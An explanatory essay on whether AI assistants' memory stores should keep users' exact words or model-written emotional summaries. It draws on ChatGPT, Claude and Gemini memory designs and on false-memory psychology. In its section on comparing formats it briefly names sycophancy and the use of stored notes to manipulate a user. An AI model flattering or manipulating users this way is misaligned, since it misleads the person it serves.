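# Should an AI assistant's memory keep users' exact words or emotional summaries of them?

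## What does an assistant keep when it remembers a user?

Assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini can bring up things that a user typed in conversations weeks or months earlier, a feature their makers call memory. Each assistant runs on a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces more text. The model itself keeps no record of past chats, because its internal numbers are set during training and ordinary use doesn't change them. If the assistant asks how last month's job interview went, other software has saved a line about the interview and pasted it into the model's input, usually where the user can't see it.

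An assistant can save a conversation word for word. It can also save a note that a model wrote about the conversation, and some of these notes describe the user's feelings. The two can lead to quite different answers later, because the saved text is the model's only record of the conversation.

### How a message becomes a memory

Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Always-On Agents*, surveyed 435 works on AI systems whose behaviour depends on what they have stored. They write that the usual design is episodic, meaning that the system gets a task, finishes it and resets. For systems that keep information, they divide the life of a stored item into ten stages, from the first observation to rollback (undoing a stored item and its effects). At its simplest, the process has three steps. The system writes an item to a store, retrieves it later, and responds with the item as part of its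 input.

Maya, an invented user, types one evening in March, "I'm so done with my sister, she forgot Mum's birthday again lol. Help me word a text to her." The assistant drafts a text and Maya sends it.

In the write step, the system selects what to store and in what form. This can happen during the chat, when the model issues a command to save something, or hours later, when a background process goes through the day's conversations. The model writing the memory has access to the whole exchange, including the "lol" and what Maya thought of the draft. Later models may not, and if the system keeps only a note, anything the note leaves out is lost.

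In May, Maya asks the same assistant to help her plan a family dinner. The system now has to do retrieval, which means selecting stored items and placing them in the model's context, the text the model works from when it answers. Some systems put the same collection of notes about the user, called the memory profile, in the context of every conversation. Others search the stored items, often by turning each one into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that items with similar meanings get similar lists. The system then turns the new request into a list the same way and picks the items with the closest lists. It is partly luck whether a search for "family dinner" finds "forgot Mum's birthday".

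The model then responds to an input that contains both Maya's new request and the retrieved text, which may not show how old it is or who wrote it. Ding and colleagues warn that a summary from months ago can override fresh evidence just because it ranks higher in retrieval. They add that cleaning up the current prompt does not help, because the problem is already in the stored memory.

### What each format would hold

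Designers can choose formats ranging from the unedited conversation to a one-line judgment of the person. Here is what each might hold after Maya's chat in March.

| Format | What the store would hold |
|---|---|
| Full transcript | Maya's message, the assistant's draft and everything after it, unchanged, with the date |
| Transcript cut into chunks | "I'm so done with my sister, she forgot Mum's birthday again lol." |
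| Extracted fact | "Has a sister. The sister has forgotten their mother's birthday more than once." |
| Session summary | "User asked for help wording a text to her sister, who had forgotten their mother's birthday." |
| Affective summary | "User harbours deep resentment toward her sister." |

The full transcript and the chunk are both verbatim records, which store what the user and the assistant wrote, unchanged and dated. But a chunk can lose context when it is cut from the transcript. The one in the table leaves out Maya's request for help with a text, and that request is a fair sign that she meant to stay on speaking terms.

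A model wrote the remaining three. An extracted fact is a short statement about the user that a model has drawn from a conversation. The standard example is "is vegetarian". Even this plain format involves some interpretation. Maya never wrote that she and her sister have the same mother, or that her sister had forgotten more than once. The model inferred the first from "Mum" and the second from "again", and both inferences are probably correct. The session summary describes what happened in the chat but drops the tone, leaving out both "so done" and "lol".

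An affective summary is a model-written note that states or implies what a user felt, feels or tends to feel. The one in the table goes well beyond Maya's message. "Deep" adds intensity, "harbours" adds duration, and "resentment" is a stronger word than anything she typed. Maya used "again" to describe her sister's repeated forgetting, whereas the note describes a lasting feeling in Maya.

In practice, the formats mix. A session summary can include a line about the user's mood, and a memory profile can hold dietary facts next to judgements of the user's character.

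### Three kinds of emotional note

Emotional summaries vary widely in the strength of their claims about a user. A reported feeling is what the user said about her own state, as in "said she was angry". An inferred state is a feeling the assistant attributes to her, as in "was angry". An inferred trait is a lasting disposition the assistant attributes to her, as in "is resentful".

For Maya, a strict report would be "said she was 'so done' with her sister", with the date. "Said she was angry" would not be a strict report, because she didn't say that. Anyone with the transcript can check the "so done" note against it, and the note stays true however the sisters get on afterwards, because it records only what Maya typed that evening.

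"Was annoyed with her sister" is an inferred state. It is probably right, but the transcript no longer settles it, because people write "so done" both when they are furious and when they are rolling their eyes. The "lol" makes eye-rolling more likely but doesn't prove it. Maya knows best, and the system may never ask her. An inferred state also needs a date, because without one, a note about an evening in March is easy to read as a description of Maya in May.

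The inferred trait, "harbours deep resentment", needs evidence from many occasions, and one message about one birthday is not enough. This kind of note is also the hardest to recognise as outdated. A system can detect that an entry about a trip to Singapore is out of date once the trip has ended, but resentment has no end date, so the note continues to apply until someone removes it or a later rewrite happens to soften it.

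The three differ grammatically only in tense and in whether they include "said she". Dropping those words helps a model compress the text, but it also removes the record of where the claim came from.

### ChatGPT from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI has twice changed what ChatGPT stores since it introduced memory. OpenAI's *Dreaming*, the post that announced the current system, gives the history. The original feature, saved memories, launched in April 2024. It wrote items only during a conversation, usually after a strong cue such as a request to remember a trip to Singapore in July. This produced a list of short entries, in effect extracted facts. Some became stale, meaning they had been true when written but no longer were. Entries could also clash. Thurrott's *OpenAI is improving how ChatGPT's memory works* quotes OpenAI's example of a user whose list contained both "I'm training for a marathon"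 and "I sprained my ankle".

In April 2025 OpenAI added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that writes memories from a user's chat history without being asked. For a year it ran alongside the saved list, and OpenAI says it was never good enough to work on its own. The architecture OpenAI released in June 2026 uses dreaming as its foundation. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports that a continuous prose profile, under headings such as work, hobbies and travel, has replaced the bullet points. The new system also updates old entries, so that "You're going to Singapore in July" becomes "You went to Singapore in July 2026" once the trip is over.

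OpenAI tested the three generations on three tasks: recalling facts about the user (such as which camera she owns), following her preferences (such as suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian), and staying current when the passage of time changes the right answer. A Chinese technology article, 爱范儿's *ChatGPT这个“做梦”功能，我希望所有AI都来抄* (2026), gives all nine success rates, and The Decoder reports the same values for seven of them.

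| Task | 2024: saved memories | 2025: saved memories and first dreaming | 2026: new dreaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Staying current | 9.4% | 52.2% | 75.1% |

These gains are large, especially in the bottom row. A list that nobody updates did very poorly on questions involving time. Continually rewriting the list fixed much of that, but about a quarter of the time-sensitive prompts still went wrong in 2026.

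The scores are less informative than they look for choosing between exact words and emotional notes. They measure the final answer, so a failure could come from writing the memory, retrieving it or using what was retrieved. All three generations rely on notes that a model wrote or selected, and OpenAI didn't compare them with a version that simply searches the verbatim record. The examples in the post concern cameras, hotels, diets and locations. OpenAI was testing extracted facts and a synthesised profile made up of such details, so a system could score well and still be quite wrong about Maya and her sister.

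According to OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can still draw on past chats themselves, as well as saved memories, the user's standing instructions, files and connected apps such as Gmail. The user sees a memory summary, which OpenAI describes as a summary of the memories that dreaming has synthesised. This summary is two rewrites away from anything the user typed, and according to the help page, it may omit details that ChatGPT can still use.

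### Claude and Gemini

Anthropic's first version of memory for Claude kept no summaries or profiles of users. As the programmer Simon Willison described it in 2025, every conversation began blank, and Claude searched the raw text of past chats when the user asked. Willison checked this by asking Claude to list its tools, and found one for searching old conversations.

Anthropic then added notes, and its help page, *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, describes two versions. In the older one, which Enterprise customers can still have, a process condenses the user's chats into a single summary and rewrites it every 24 hours. In the newer one, Claude saves separate topics during the chat. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* describes these topics as short files that a user can open and edit one by one. Paying users can still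 search their original chats through a separate feature, which links back to the conversations it draws on.

OpenAI moved from separate entries to a continuous synthesis, while Anthropic did roughly the reverse. Both kept the underlying transcripts. Neither these changes nor OpenAI's scores settle which format is better in itself. The scores favour OpenAI's synthesised profile over its old list of entries, but that list relied on users to keep it up to date, whereas Claude updates its separate topics as the user chats.

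By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion, politics or gender identity. These named categories do not include moods or family quarrels, and Anthropic lists "the people and places in your work and life" among the things Claude does remember. Claude might therefore save a topic file about Maya's sister from Maya's message. Whether the file would contain the forgotten birthday or the deep resentment depends on how the model words it when writing the file.

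Google's Gemini separates what the user dictates from what the system works out. Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps* explains how a user can type in a statement for Gemini to remember, and treats this separately from Gemini's ability to look back at old chats. The typed statement is unusual because it is stored in the user's own words. A later feature, Personal Intelligence, also draws on connected apps such as Gmail and Google Photos, and Google promises to personalise answers with "insights about you, your relationships, and people in your world". To make Gemini forget something that came from a connected app, a user has to delete every chat that contains it and also disconnect the app. Google requires both steps because Gemini might otherwise still find the information in the app or in the old chats, which also serve as a store.

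In November 2026 Google began showing Gemini users a summary of what the assistant remembers about them. The release, reported in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit* (Keverenge, 2026), was officially for adult subscribers in the United States but also worked on a free account abroad. *Google upgrades Gemini with Memory summary* (Emirates 24|7, 2026) lists headings that include personal data and important relationships, professional background and projects, and travel and devices. Maya's sister would presumably appear under relationships.

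Companies' advertising for memory has also shifted its focus from what users said to who they are. In *A Durable Synthesis of You*, Gaertner (2026) traces the change from OpenAI's early promise to save people from repeating information to the April 2025 claim by Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman that Copilot "remembers not just what you said, but who you are". Gaertner objects that such a store holds "less what you said than what a system decided you meant". Advertising is poor evidence of how a system works, as Gaertner grants, but Suleyman correctly distinguishes a verbatim record ("what you said") from what is, where feelings are concerned, an inferred trait ("who you are").

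### How to compare the formats

To be accurate, an emotional note must match both what Maya said and what she meant, and it can get the first right but the second wrong. A transcript preserves her words exactly, but the model has to work out her meaning again each time it reads them. Notes can also drift, which means their content changes through rewriting and not because of new evidence. Drift matters most in systems that use consolidation, where many stored items are rewritten into fewer, more general ones, as in ChatGPT's dreaming and Claude's older daily synthesis. For example, "Annoyed with her sister" could become "has a difficult relationship with her sister" even if Maya never mentioned the subject again.

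Manipulation risk is the risk that the assistant, or whoever controls it, will use the stored material to manipulate Maya. The mild and common form is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter a user at the expense of accuracy. An assistant with "deep resentment" in its context may readily side with Maya in her next quarrel, even if she is wrong.

Correction concerns whether Maya can find a wrong note, change it and have the change last. Exposure concerns what other people learn if they see the store, through a data breach, a court order or a laptop left open in the kitchen. The transcript's obvious weakness here is that it contains everything, but the one-line summary might well hurt the sister more than the original joke would.

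Auditability is whether anyone can later work out why a note exists. This requires a provenance link, which is a pointer from the note to the exact messages a model drew it from, and those messages must still be stored. Ding and colleagues found that research on stored state has focused more on accumulating and retrieving it than on governing or repairing it. So there is much more evidence on accuracy than on correction or audit, and most of it concerns facts and tasks, with very little on feelings.

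## What does fuzzy-trace theory say about exact and interpreted memory?

People, too, keep more than one kind of memory of a conversation. The morning after Maya sent her message about her sister, she could probably have repeated it almost word for word. By May she can't, but she still knows that her sister forgot the birthday and that she herself was fed up. Fuzzy-trace theory, which the psychologists Charles Brainerd and Valerie Reyna proposed in the 1990s, describes how these two kinds of memory work together and what goes wrong when a person has only one.

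Brainerd and Reyna's evidence comes mostly from people who studied words, sentences and pictures. None of the memory experiments below involved an AI system or a note about anyone's feelings, so they can't settle which format an assistant should use. But they show quite precisely what people can do with an exact memory that they can't do with a memory of the meaning.

### Two traces of one event

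A verbatim trace is a person's memory of the surface form of an experience, such as the exact words, numbers or pictures. A gist trace is their memory of its meaning. Obidziński and Nieznański (2022), in *Context and target recollection for words and pictures in young adults*, give the example of seeing the word "doctor" on a piece of paper. The verbatim trace holds the look and sound of the word, while the gist trace holds the idea of a person with a medical degree who helps ill people and the fact that "physician" means much the same.

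Reyna (2012) argues in *A new intuitionism* that people form a memory trace of the exact words and another of their meaning at roughly the same time, from the same experience, and store and retrieve them separately. Psychologists of language once assumed that people work out the meaning from the words and then discard the words. Reyna calls this view a popular misconception.

Some of the evidence comes from cases where people have one trace without the other. If an experimenter flashes "doctor" on a screen too briefly for people to identify it, they still respond faster to "nurse" afterwards, so they picked up some of the meaning. Nonsense syllables leave a verbatim trace with no meaning attached, and both the memory of them and any mistaken recognition of similar syllables soon disappear.

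Reyna and her colleague Kiernan tested whether verbatim and gist memory are separate by having people read sentences such as "The bird is in the cage" and "The cage is under the table". People later had to say whether they had read "The bird is under the table", which follows from the other two but wasn't among the sentences. Shortly after reading, people who recognised a real sentence were no more or less likely to accept an inference from it, which would be odd if one memory were derived from the other. A week later, people who accepted the real sentence were more likely to accept the inference too. Reyna's explanation is that the verbatim traces had mostly become inaccessible by then, and people were judging both sentences by their gist.

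Because verbatim traces fade faster than gist, Reyna argues that, other things being equal, witnesses with false memories will be more consistent from one interview to the next than witnesses who remember correctly. Soon after an event, a true memory rests on the verbatim trace, but some weeks later it rests on the gist. A false memory that fits the meaning of the event rests on gist both times.

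Consistency is just as weak a sign of accuracy in an assistant. If Maya's memory profile contains "harbours deep resentment toward her sister", the assistant may describe her that way in April, May and June. She could easily take the repetition for confirmation, even though every description came from the same note.

### Remembering a word that was never on the list

The best-known experiments on false memory use lists of words. In 1959 James Deese, a psychologist at Johns Hopkins University, read 12-word lists to 50 undergraduates and asked them to recall each list straight away. The words on each list were all associated with one word that he had left out. The share of students who recalled the missing word ranged from almost none to 44%, depending on the list.

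Few psychologists took notice until Henry Roediger and Kathleen McDermott repeated the experiment, and the procedure is now called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott (DRM) paradigm. A typical list includes "bed", "rest", "awake", "tired" and "dream", but not "sleep". In their first experiment, published in 1995, Roediger and McDermott read six of Deese's most effective lists to a class. The students recalled the missing word 40% of the time. They then rated how sure they were that they had heard each of 42 words, though they had heard only 12 of them. Most were confident that they had heard the missing words.

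In a second experiment, which used lists of 15 words, participants marked each word they recognised as "remember" if they could relive hearing it, or "know" if they were sure it had been on the list but could not relive hearing it. They chose "remember" for 72% of the missing words they recognised, although Roediger and McDermott had expected those words to seem merely familiar. *Short-Term Phantom Recollection in 8–10-Year-Olds and Young Adults* gives matching figures from DRM research, in which people accepted 81% of the missing words and claimed to remember 58%.

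Fuzzy-trace theory attributes the error to the meaning that the words on a list share. Each word strengthens the same gist, roughly "going to sleep", which the missing word fits as well as any word on the list. Gist therefore supports both the true memory of "bed" and the false memory of "sleep", while the verbatim trace supports "bed" but counts against "sleep". When a person judges something that fits the meaning but never happened, the two traces have opposite effects, and the gist becomes relatively more influential over time. Brainerd, Reyna and Kneer found that, after longer delays, people recognised fewer of the words they had studied and accepted more unstudied words that fitted the gist.

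Brainerd and Reyna call the vivid version of the error phantom recollection. Nieznański, Ford and Obidziński (2023), in *Representation of shared surface information and false memory*, contrast it with familiarity, which is only a feeling that an item resembles what one studied. In phantom recollection, a strong gist makes people seem to remember details they never experienced, such as the experimenter's voice reading out "sleep". People usually take such details as proof that a memory is real.

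Roediger and his colleagues later found that warning people about the effect before they heard the lists reduced it, but warning them afterwards, just before recall, made no difference. By then, many of them presumably no longer had the exact memory they needed to act on the warning.

Critics such as Kathy Pezdek and Shirley Lam object that falsely recognising one extra word is very different from inventing a childhood event. That is fair, and it is also very different from misremembering a quarrel. Roediger and McDermott's answer was that students tested on dull material after a short wait ought to be about as accurate as people ever are.

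### Ruling out a plausible falsehood

Exact memory can override gist through a process called recollection rejection. Brainerd, Reyna and colleagues (2003), in *Recollection rejection*, consider someone who has read the word "couch" and is later asked whether they read "sofa". The person might say yes because the meaning fits, but "sofa" can also bring back the exact memory of "couch", which leads them to say no. *Children's Use of Memory Editing Strategies to Reject Source Misinformation* (2018) describes this process as searching memory for something that can logically disconfirm the doubtful event.

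Remembering "couch" rules out "sofa" only if the person also assumes that the list had just one of the two words.

Brainerd, Reyna and Mojardin put these processes into a mathematical model in 1999, under the name conjoint recognition. The part that matters here applies when people have instructions to accept only the words they studied, and then see a related word that they didn't study. The probability that they wrongly accept it is

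(1 − R)G + (1 − R)(1 − G)b

R is the probability of recollection rejection, in which "sofa" brings back the exact memory of "couch". If that fails, G is the probability that "sofa" seems similar enough in gist for the person to say yes. If neither happens, the person guesses yes with probability b. *A Simplified Conjoint Recognition Paradigm* (Stahl and Klauer, 2008) sets out the original model with the same branches but different letters.

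Nobody can observe R or G directly, since a person who says yes to "sofa" may be relying on gist or guessing. Experiments based on the 1999 model therefore give different groups different instructions. One group accepts only studied words, another accepts only related words, and another accepts both. An exact memory of "couch" leads to a no for "sofa" in the studied-words group and a yes in the other two, whereas the model assumes that gist alone leads to a yes in all three. Researchers can therefore separate exact memory from gist by comparing the groups' answers.

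If G is 0.6, b is 0.1 and R is 0.2, the gist route contributes 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and guessing contributes 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.032, so the person accepts the false word with a probability of about 0.51. If R falls to 0.05, the probability rises to 0.57 + 0.038, or about 0.61. The error becomes more likely only because the person has lost some exact memory, since their grasp of the meaning and willingness to guess haven't changed. With no exact memory left, R is zero and the probability is 0.64.

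Stahl and Klauer tested how seeing a studied word again affects R. They used German word lists, including pairs of names for the same job, such as "barber" and "hairdresser", and a simplified procedure in which a single group sorts words into studied, related and new. When the test showed people the studied word before its relative, the estimate of R was 0.72, compared with 0.23 in a control group. In a further experiment, the estimates were 0.73 and 0.00. The control estimates are imprecise, with margins of error that reach above 0.6, but the difference was statistically reliable in both experiments. In the example above, with the same G and b, an R of 0.72 gives false acceptance of about 0.18, and an R of 0.23 gives about 0.49.

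People who had just seen the original were much better at rejecting something that only resembled it. This is probably the most useful result in this literature for anyone designing a memory store.

### When gist works better than detail

Gist is not necessarily inferior to verbatim memory. Reyna has argued for much of her career that adults make decisions mainly by gist, and that they are often right to.

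Her evidence includes research on how doctors in emergency departments judge whether a patient with chest pain is at risk of a heart attack. Reyna and her colleagues compared more and less expert physicians and tracked what happened to the patients. They found that cardiologists were better at telling high-risk from low-risk patients, and that the more expert doctors used less information and processed it less precisely. In other experiments, when the numbers in a problem pointed to the wrong answer and the overall sense to the right one, people reasoned better once their memory of the numbers had faded.

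Reyna also reports a randomised trial in which researchers followed more than 800 adolescents for a year. A course that taught the gist of risky choices reduced risk-taking more than a control course or another full risk-reduction course. Reyna's wider research on teenagers suggests why. Those who agreed with blunt principles such as "It only takes once to get pregnant" took fewer sexual risks, whereas weighing exact odds could make a small one-off risk look worth taking. A separate research team, in *The effect of a supplementary ('gist-based') information leaflet on colorectal cancer knowledge*, counts two randomised trials in which materials based on the theory improved people's understanding and had lasting effects on health. Reyna was a lead author of one of these trials.

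In *When Irrational Biases Are Smart*, Reyna (2018) acknowledges that relying on gist can cause errors. Most people prefer saving 200 out of 600 lives for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. When the same options are described as 400 certain deaths or a two-in-three chance of 600 deaths, most prefer to gamble. Gist explains the switch because people prefer saving some lives to possibly saving none, and prefer possibly having no deaths to having some. Reyna found a larger switch in experienced intelligence officers than in students. Doctors make such errors too. Reyna asked 82 physicians whether a patient who tested positive for a disease was closer to 30% or 70% likely to have it, given that the disease affects 10% of patients and the test is 80% accurate. Only 31% chose the correct answer, 30%.

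The case for gist is strongest when an assistant's task is to help rather than to report what was said. When Maya plans the family dinner, a note that "there has been some friction with her sister" may help her more than a transcript about one forgotten birthday. If she asks what she wrote in March, the assistant needs her exact words. Reyna similarly distinguishes a courtroom, where witnesses should report only what they saw or heard, from a classroom test, where a correct paraphrase is as good as the original sentence.

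But the experts in Reyna's studies took in and kept both the details and the gist, even though they relied on the gist. Their ability to rely on it came from years of cases. According to Reyna, people who don't yet understand a subject, such as patients who have just heard a rare diagnosis, fall back on the exact words. An assistant that knows Maya's sister from one message is much closer to that patient than to the cardiologist.

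### How stored text differs from a human trace

The verbatim record is like a verbatim trace in some ways, and the summary like a gist trace, but the differences matter more than the similarities.

A summarising system reads the user's words, extracts a meaning from them and, in designs that keep only notes, drops the words. Reyna says people don't derive gist from the verbatim trace in this way, so the two can serve as some check on each other. The system's summary comes only from the transcript. If the model misreads "so done" when it writes the note, the note will contain the error, and once the transcript is gone there is no other record to check it against.

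A store that holds only summaries therefore cannot perform recollection rejection, so R is zero for any question about whether a user said particular words. Suppose that in June Maya asks whether she really said that she hated her sister. With the verbatim record, the assistant can find her "so done" message, see that the wording is different, search the other chats and tell her no. With only the summary "User harbours deep resentment toward her sister", the word "hated" fits well enough, and the assistant has no evidence against it.

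The worked example's 0.64 isn't an estimate of how often such an assistant would go wrong, and the formula doesn't allow for a model replying that it doesn't have Maya's exact words. A summary can still rule out some false claims. For example, "User asked for help wording a text to her sister" would rule out the claim that Maya had refused all contact that evening. But a summary can't rule out a false claim that agrees with it. A note that quotes "so done" is a partial exception, because it keeps some of her exact words.

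Stored messages also last longer than a person's verbatim traces, which fade within days. A message is identical after ten years. Software's weak point is retrieval. An embedding search for a question about hating her sister might well return the "so done" message, much as "sofa" brings back "couch", but it might also miss the message among several hundred other chats. For a verbatim record, R therefore depends on how good the search is and whether the model compares the wording once it has the message.

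An incomplete search can cause the opposite error. Suppose that Maya did type "I hate her" in another chat, but the search returns only the birthday message. The assistant could then quote that message as evidence that she never said it. To prove that she didn't, it would have to search everything she wrote. Stahl and Klauer discuss a similar error in human memory, called erroneous recollection rejection, in which a word that a person studied reminds them of a similar word, and they wrongly reject the one they studied.

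A complete record can prove that a user never said something, which human memory rarely can. People sometimes conclude that something didn't happen because they would have remembered it, but this works only for memorable events such as a house fire, not for a passing remark. With a complete record, a program can search every message for the word "hate". The word's absence from a summary is very weak evidence that the user never wrote it, because a summary leaves out most of what anyone said.

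The largest difference is that an affective summary records the listener's gist rather than the user's. In Reyna's account, the gist of an experience includes what it means to the person who had it, given her life history and culture. Maya's gist of that evening draws on years of birthdays, how the sisters tease each other and what she means by "lol", while the assistant had one message to go on. People also take several gists from a single event, some narrow and some broad. Maya could think of the evening as "she forgot again", as "I was tired and snappy" or as "we always make it up in the end", whereas the note has one wording. The findings in favour of gist concern people who used their own understanding to make their own decisions, so even if relying on gist is as wise for people as Reyna believes, it doesn't follow that relying on an assistant's summary is.

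### Rival accounts of false memory

Theories that compete with fuzzy-trace theory point to different weaknesses in an assistant's memory. Otgaar, Mangiulli and colleagues (2023) describe two of these theories in *External and internal influences yield similar memory effects*.

According to the source-monitoring framework, people infer where a memory came from instead of remembering it directly. They rely on the memory's qualities, such as how vivid it is or whether it seems to involve their own thinking. A false memory is then an error about the source, as when a witness mistakes a police officer's suggestion for something she saw. *False memories in forensic psychology* adds that people are more likely to make this error when the suggestion is plausible and fits what they already know, and that they tend to reject blatant suggestions.

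For an assistant, this theory would predict that labels matter at least as much as exact words. A short note that reliably separates "Maya said" from "the model inferred" should prevent many errors even without a transcript, while a verbatim record with poor labels should still cause them. Suppose the text that the assistant drafted in March included "I was really hurt that you forgot". If the system later retrieves that exact line without its author's name, it could attribute to Maya a feeling that the assistant made up.

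In associative-activation theory, the other rival, false memories come from links between ideas. Hearing "bed" and "dream" activates "sleep", and the person later mistakes the activated word for one she heard. If something similar happens in a language model, keeping the exact words would protect Maya less than fuzzy-trace theory implies, because the model could produce "resentment" every time it reads "so done" next to "again". Reyna objects that association alone can't explain why false memories stay so stable over time. But even a model that misreads the transcript in May can reread it in June, when Maya can correct the mistake, which wouldn't be possible with only a note written in March.

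Researchers who use fuzzy-trace methods also disagree about the number of traces. Obidziński and Nieznański report that, in a large analysis of past experiments, the results fit better with a third trace for context, such as the colour of a word or the sounds in the room. For an AI assistant, context would be the date and the surrounding conversation, which a chunk of transcript can lack. Nieznański and colleagues found signs of gist in people's memory for abstract shapes, which have no obvious meaning, so gist may include visual patterns. They also found that different versions of the conjoint-recognition model led to partly different conclusions from the same kind of experiment, so estimates of R and G are best treated as rough.

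Schooler (1998), in *The Distinctions of False and Fuzzy Memories*, raises the objection most relevant to emotional notes. He argues that the theory is good at explaining fuzzy memories, in which a person has a real but vague memory and accepts something that fits it, but less good at explaining the effects of misinformation, in which someone else supplies a false detail after the event. "Was annoyed with her sister" is fuzzy in this sense, because it is a vaguer version of something Maya did express. "Harbours deep resentment" adds a claim she never made. If she reads it in her memory summary in June, she is more like a witness who has been told what she saw than a student trying to recall a list.

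## How do people come to misremember feelings?

People partly rebuild the past when they remember it, using what they have learned since and what they now think. Psychologists call this reconstructive memory, and have studied it with stories, films and faces, and with the feelings people had about elections, exams and their own mothers. Maya may therefore misremember in June how she felt one evening in March, even though she is the obvious person to ask if a note about her feelings looks wrong.

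None of these studies used an AI assistant's notes. The closest thing to a stored note is a participant's own dated rating of her feelings, made at the time, which contains nothing that a model inferred.

### A ghost story and a car crash

The Cambridge psychologist Frederic Bartlett published the classic experiments in 1932. He had people read "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story in which a young man joins a war party, decides that his companions are ghosts, and dies at sunrise after something black comes out of his mouth. In repeated reproduction, the same person wrote the story from memory about 15 minutes after reading it, and again weeks, months or years later. In serial reproduction, each person worked from the previous person's version, as in the game of telephone.

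When people in Bartlett's study retold a story from memory, they changed canoes to boats and seal hunting to fishing. *Familiar story structures possess an evolutionary edge in memory* recounts that they also reordered events, dropped parts that didn't fit their expectations of a story, and added causal links they felt were missing. Bartlett called such expectations schemas.

In 1999, Bergman and Roediger noted in *Can Bartlett's repeated reproduction experiments be replicated?* that several partial attempts to repeat the result had failed. They followed Bartlett's procedure more closely, testing people after 15 minutes, a week and six months, and found that people's versions of the story became more distorted. In *Sociocultural mediators of remembering*, 20 people who recalled the story in pairs changed it in much the same ways as people working alone.

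Timing explains some of the disagreement. Wheeler and Roediger found in *Disparate Effects of Repeated Testing* that recall tends to improve from one test to the next when the tests are close together, even for Bartlett's story, and to get worse when they are far apart. *Bartlett revisited* used word lists to compare Bartlett's two procedures, in which either one person recalls the material repeatedly or each person in a chain recalls the previous person's version. Recall of the original words held steady with one person but fell markedly along the chain. An assistant's memory is more like the chain when a later model has only the note to work from.

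A language model can distort the story too. *Hippocampo-neocortical interaction as compressive retrieval-augmented generation* describes a simulation of how the brain stores memories. Researchers compressed "The War of the Ghosts", trained the model Mistral 7B on its own reconstruction of the story, and then gave it the opening words. The model produced a version further from the original than the compressed one.

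Bartlett's work does not show that memory is generally unreliable. *Misremembering Bartlett* (2002) points out that he also recorded impressively detailed and accurate recall, and that neither his experiments nor his theory justifies his more sweeping statements.

Bartlett's readers distorted the story without any help, but Elizabeth Loftus showed that someone else's wording can also distort a memory. In 1974, she and John Palmer showed 150 students a short film of a car crash. They asked 50 students how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other, asked another 50 how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other, and asked the rest nothing about speed. A week later, they asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. There was none in the film, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the others.

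This is an early example of the misinformation effect, in which information people receive after an event changes what they report about it. Psychologists disagree about what happens to the original memory. Michael McCloskey and Maria Zaragoza argued in 1985 that misinformation often fills a gap in memory rather than overwriting anything. In their experiments, people saw a hammer and then read that it was a screwdriver. When they had to choose between a hammer and a wrench, they picked the hammer about as often as people who hadn't been misled. If that is right, a misleading note about Maya's sister needn't destroy Maya's memory of the evening, and seeing her original message might bring some of it back.

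### Remembered feelings follow current ones

Memories of feelings are harder to check than memories of events, because feelings can't be filmed. Linda Levine, a psychologist at the University of California, Irvine, therefore asks people to rate their feelings soon after an event and to recall those ratings months later.

In *Reconstructing memory for emotions*, Levine (1997) studied supporters of Ross Perot, who abruptly left the American presidential race in July 1992 and later returned. In the study, 227 supporters rated their reactions to his withdrawal, and 147 of them recalled those reactions after the November election. Supporters who thought well of Perot in November remembered being more hopeful and less angry than they had said at the time. Those who had turned against him remembered being less hopeful than they had reported, but no less angry.

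*Remembering Facts versus Feelings in the Wake of Political Events* (Levine, Murphy and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger study. About two days after Donald Trump's election in 2016, 571 people rated how happy, angry and scared they were on a scale from 1 to 9. Six months later, the same people rated how they felt at that point and how they remembered feeling after the election, and answered 15 multiple-choice questions about the campaign.

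To get a single score for each occasion, the researchers subtracted the average of anger and fear from happiness, which gives a number between −8 and 8. They then calculated accuracy as

100 × (1 − |felt − remembered| / 16)

A person who felt 2 and remembered 6 would therefore score 75%. The average score was about 91%, a typical miss of about a point and a half on a 16-point range, so most people remembered roughly how they had felt. But only 22% remembered their exact score, while 41% remembered a more negative reaction than they had reported and 37% a more positive one.

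The direction of the error depended on how people's feelings had changed. Those who had become more negative about the result overestimated their original anger and fear, and those who had become more positive underestimated them. People whose feelings hadn't changed showed little bias. Levine and her colleagues found the same pattern in 733 people who recalled their reactions to Ireland's 2018 abortion referendum. These correlations can't prove that the change in feeling caused the change in memory.

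The American sample included 33 people with highly superior autobiographical memory, a rare ability to recall events from their own lives in great detail, often decades later. They answered 62% of the campaign questions correctly, compared with 51% for everyone else, but remembered their feelings no better. Across both studies, Levine and colleagues found no link between remembering the facts and remembering the feelings after controlling for how important people thought the event was.

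Reading her old messages would give Maya the facts of the evening, and that may well help her more than a good memory for campaign trivia helped these voters. But knowing exactly what happened evidently doesn't tell people how they felt about it, so we shouldn't expect too much from the transcript.

### Do people remember feeling worse than they did?

People often overestimate past negative feelings, though the size of the error varies and some studies find the reverse. In *Depression history and memory bias for specific daily emotions* (Urban, Charles and colleagues, 2018), 1,657 American adults reported their emotions on eight consecutive days and then looked back over the week. They overestimated how often they had felt negative emotions, anger most of all, but not positive ones. The bias was strongest in people with a recent history of depression.

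*Overestimating the intensity of negative feelings in autobiographical memory* (Castillo, Fan and colleagues, 2024) found the same tendency over longer periods, using five-point scales.

| Event | Felt at the time | Remembered about a year later | Felt when remembering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks of September 11, 2001 | 3.45 | 3.76 | 2.81 |
| Stress during the COVID-19 pandemic | 2.30 | 2.40 | 2.11 |

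People who currently felt worse also remembered having felt worse, as Levine would predict. But on average people felt better after a year, so if their memories had only shifted towards their current feelings, they should have remembered milder feelings than they first reported. They remembered stronger ones, so something else must also affect memory. The questions could explain part of this for September 11, since people first reported how they felt at that moment but later recalled how they felt in the two weeks after the attacks. In the pandemic survey, people recalled their stress on the date they first took part, and they overestimated it by only a tenth of a point.

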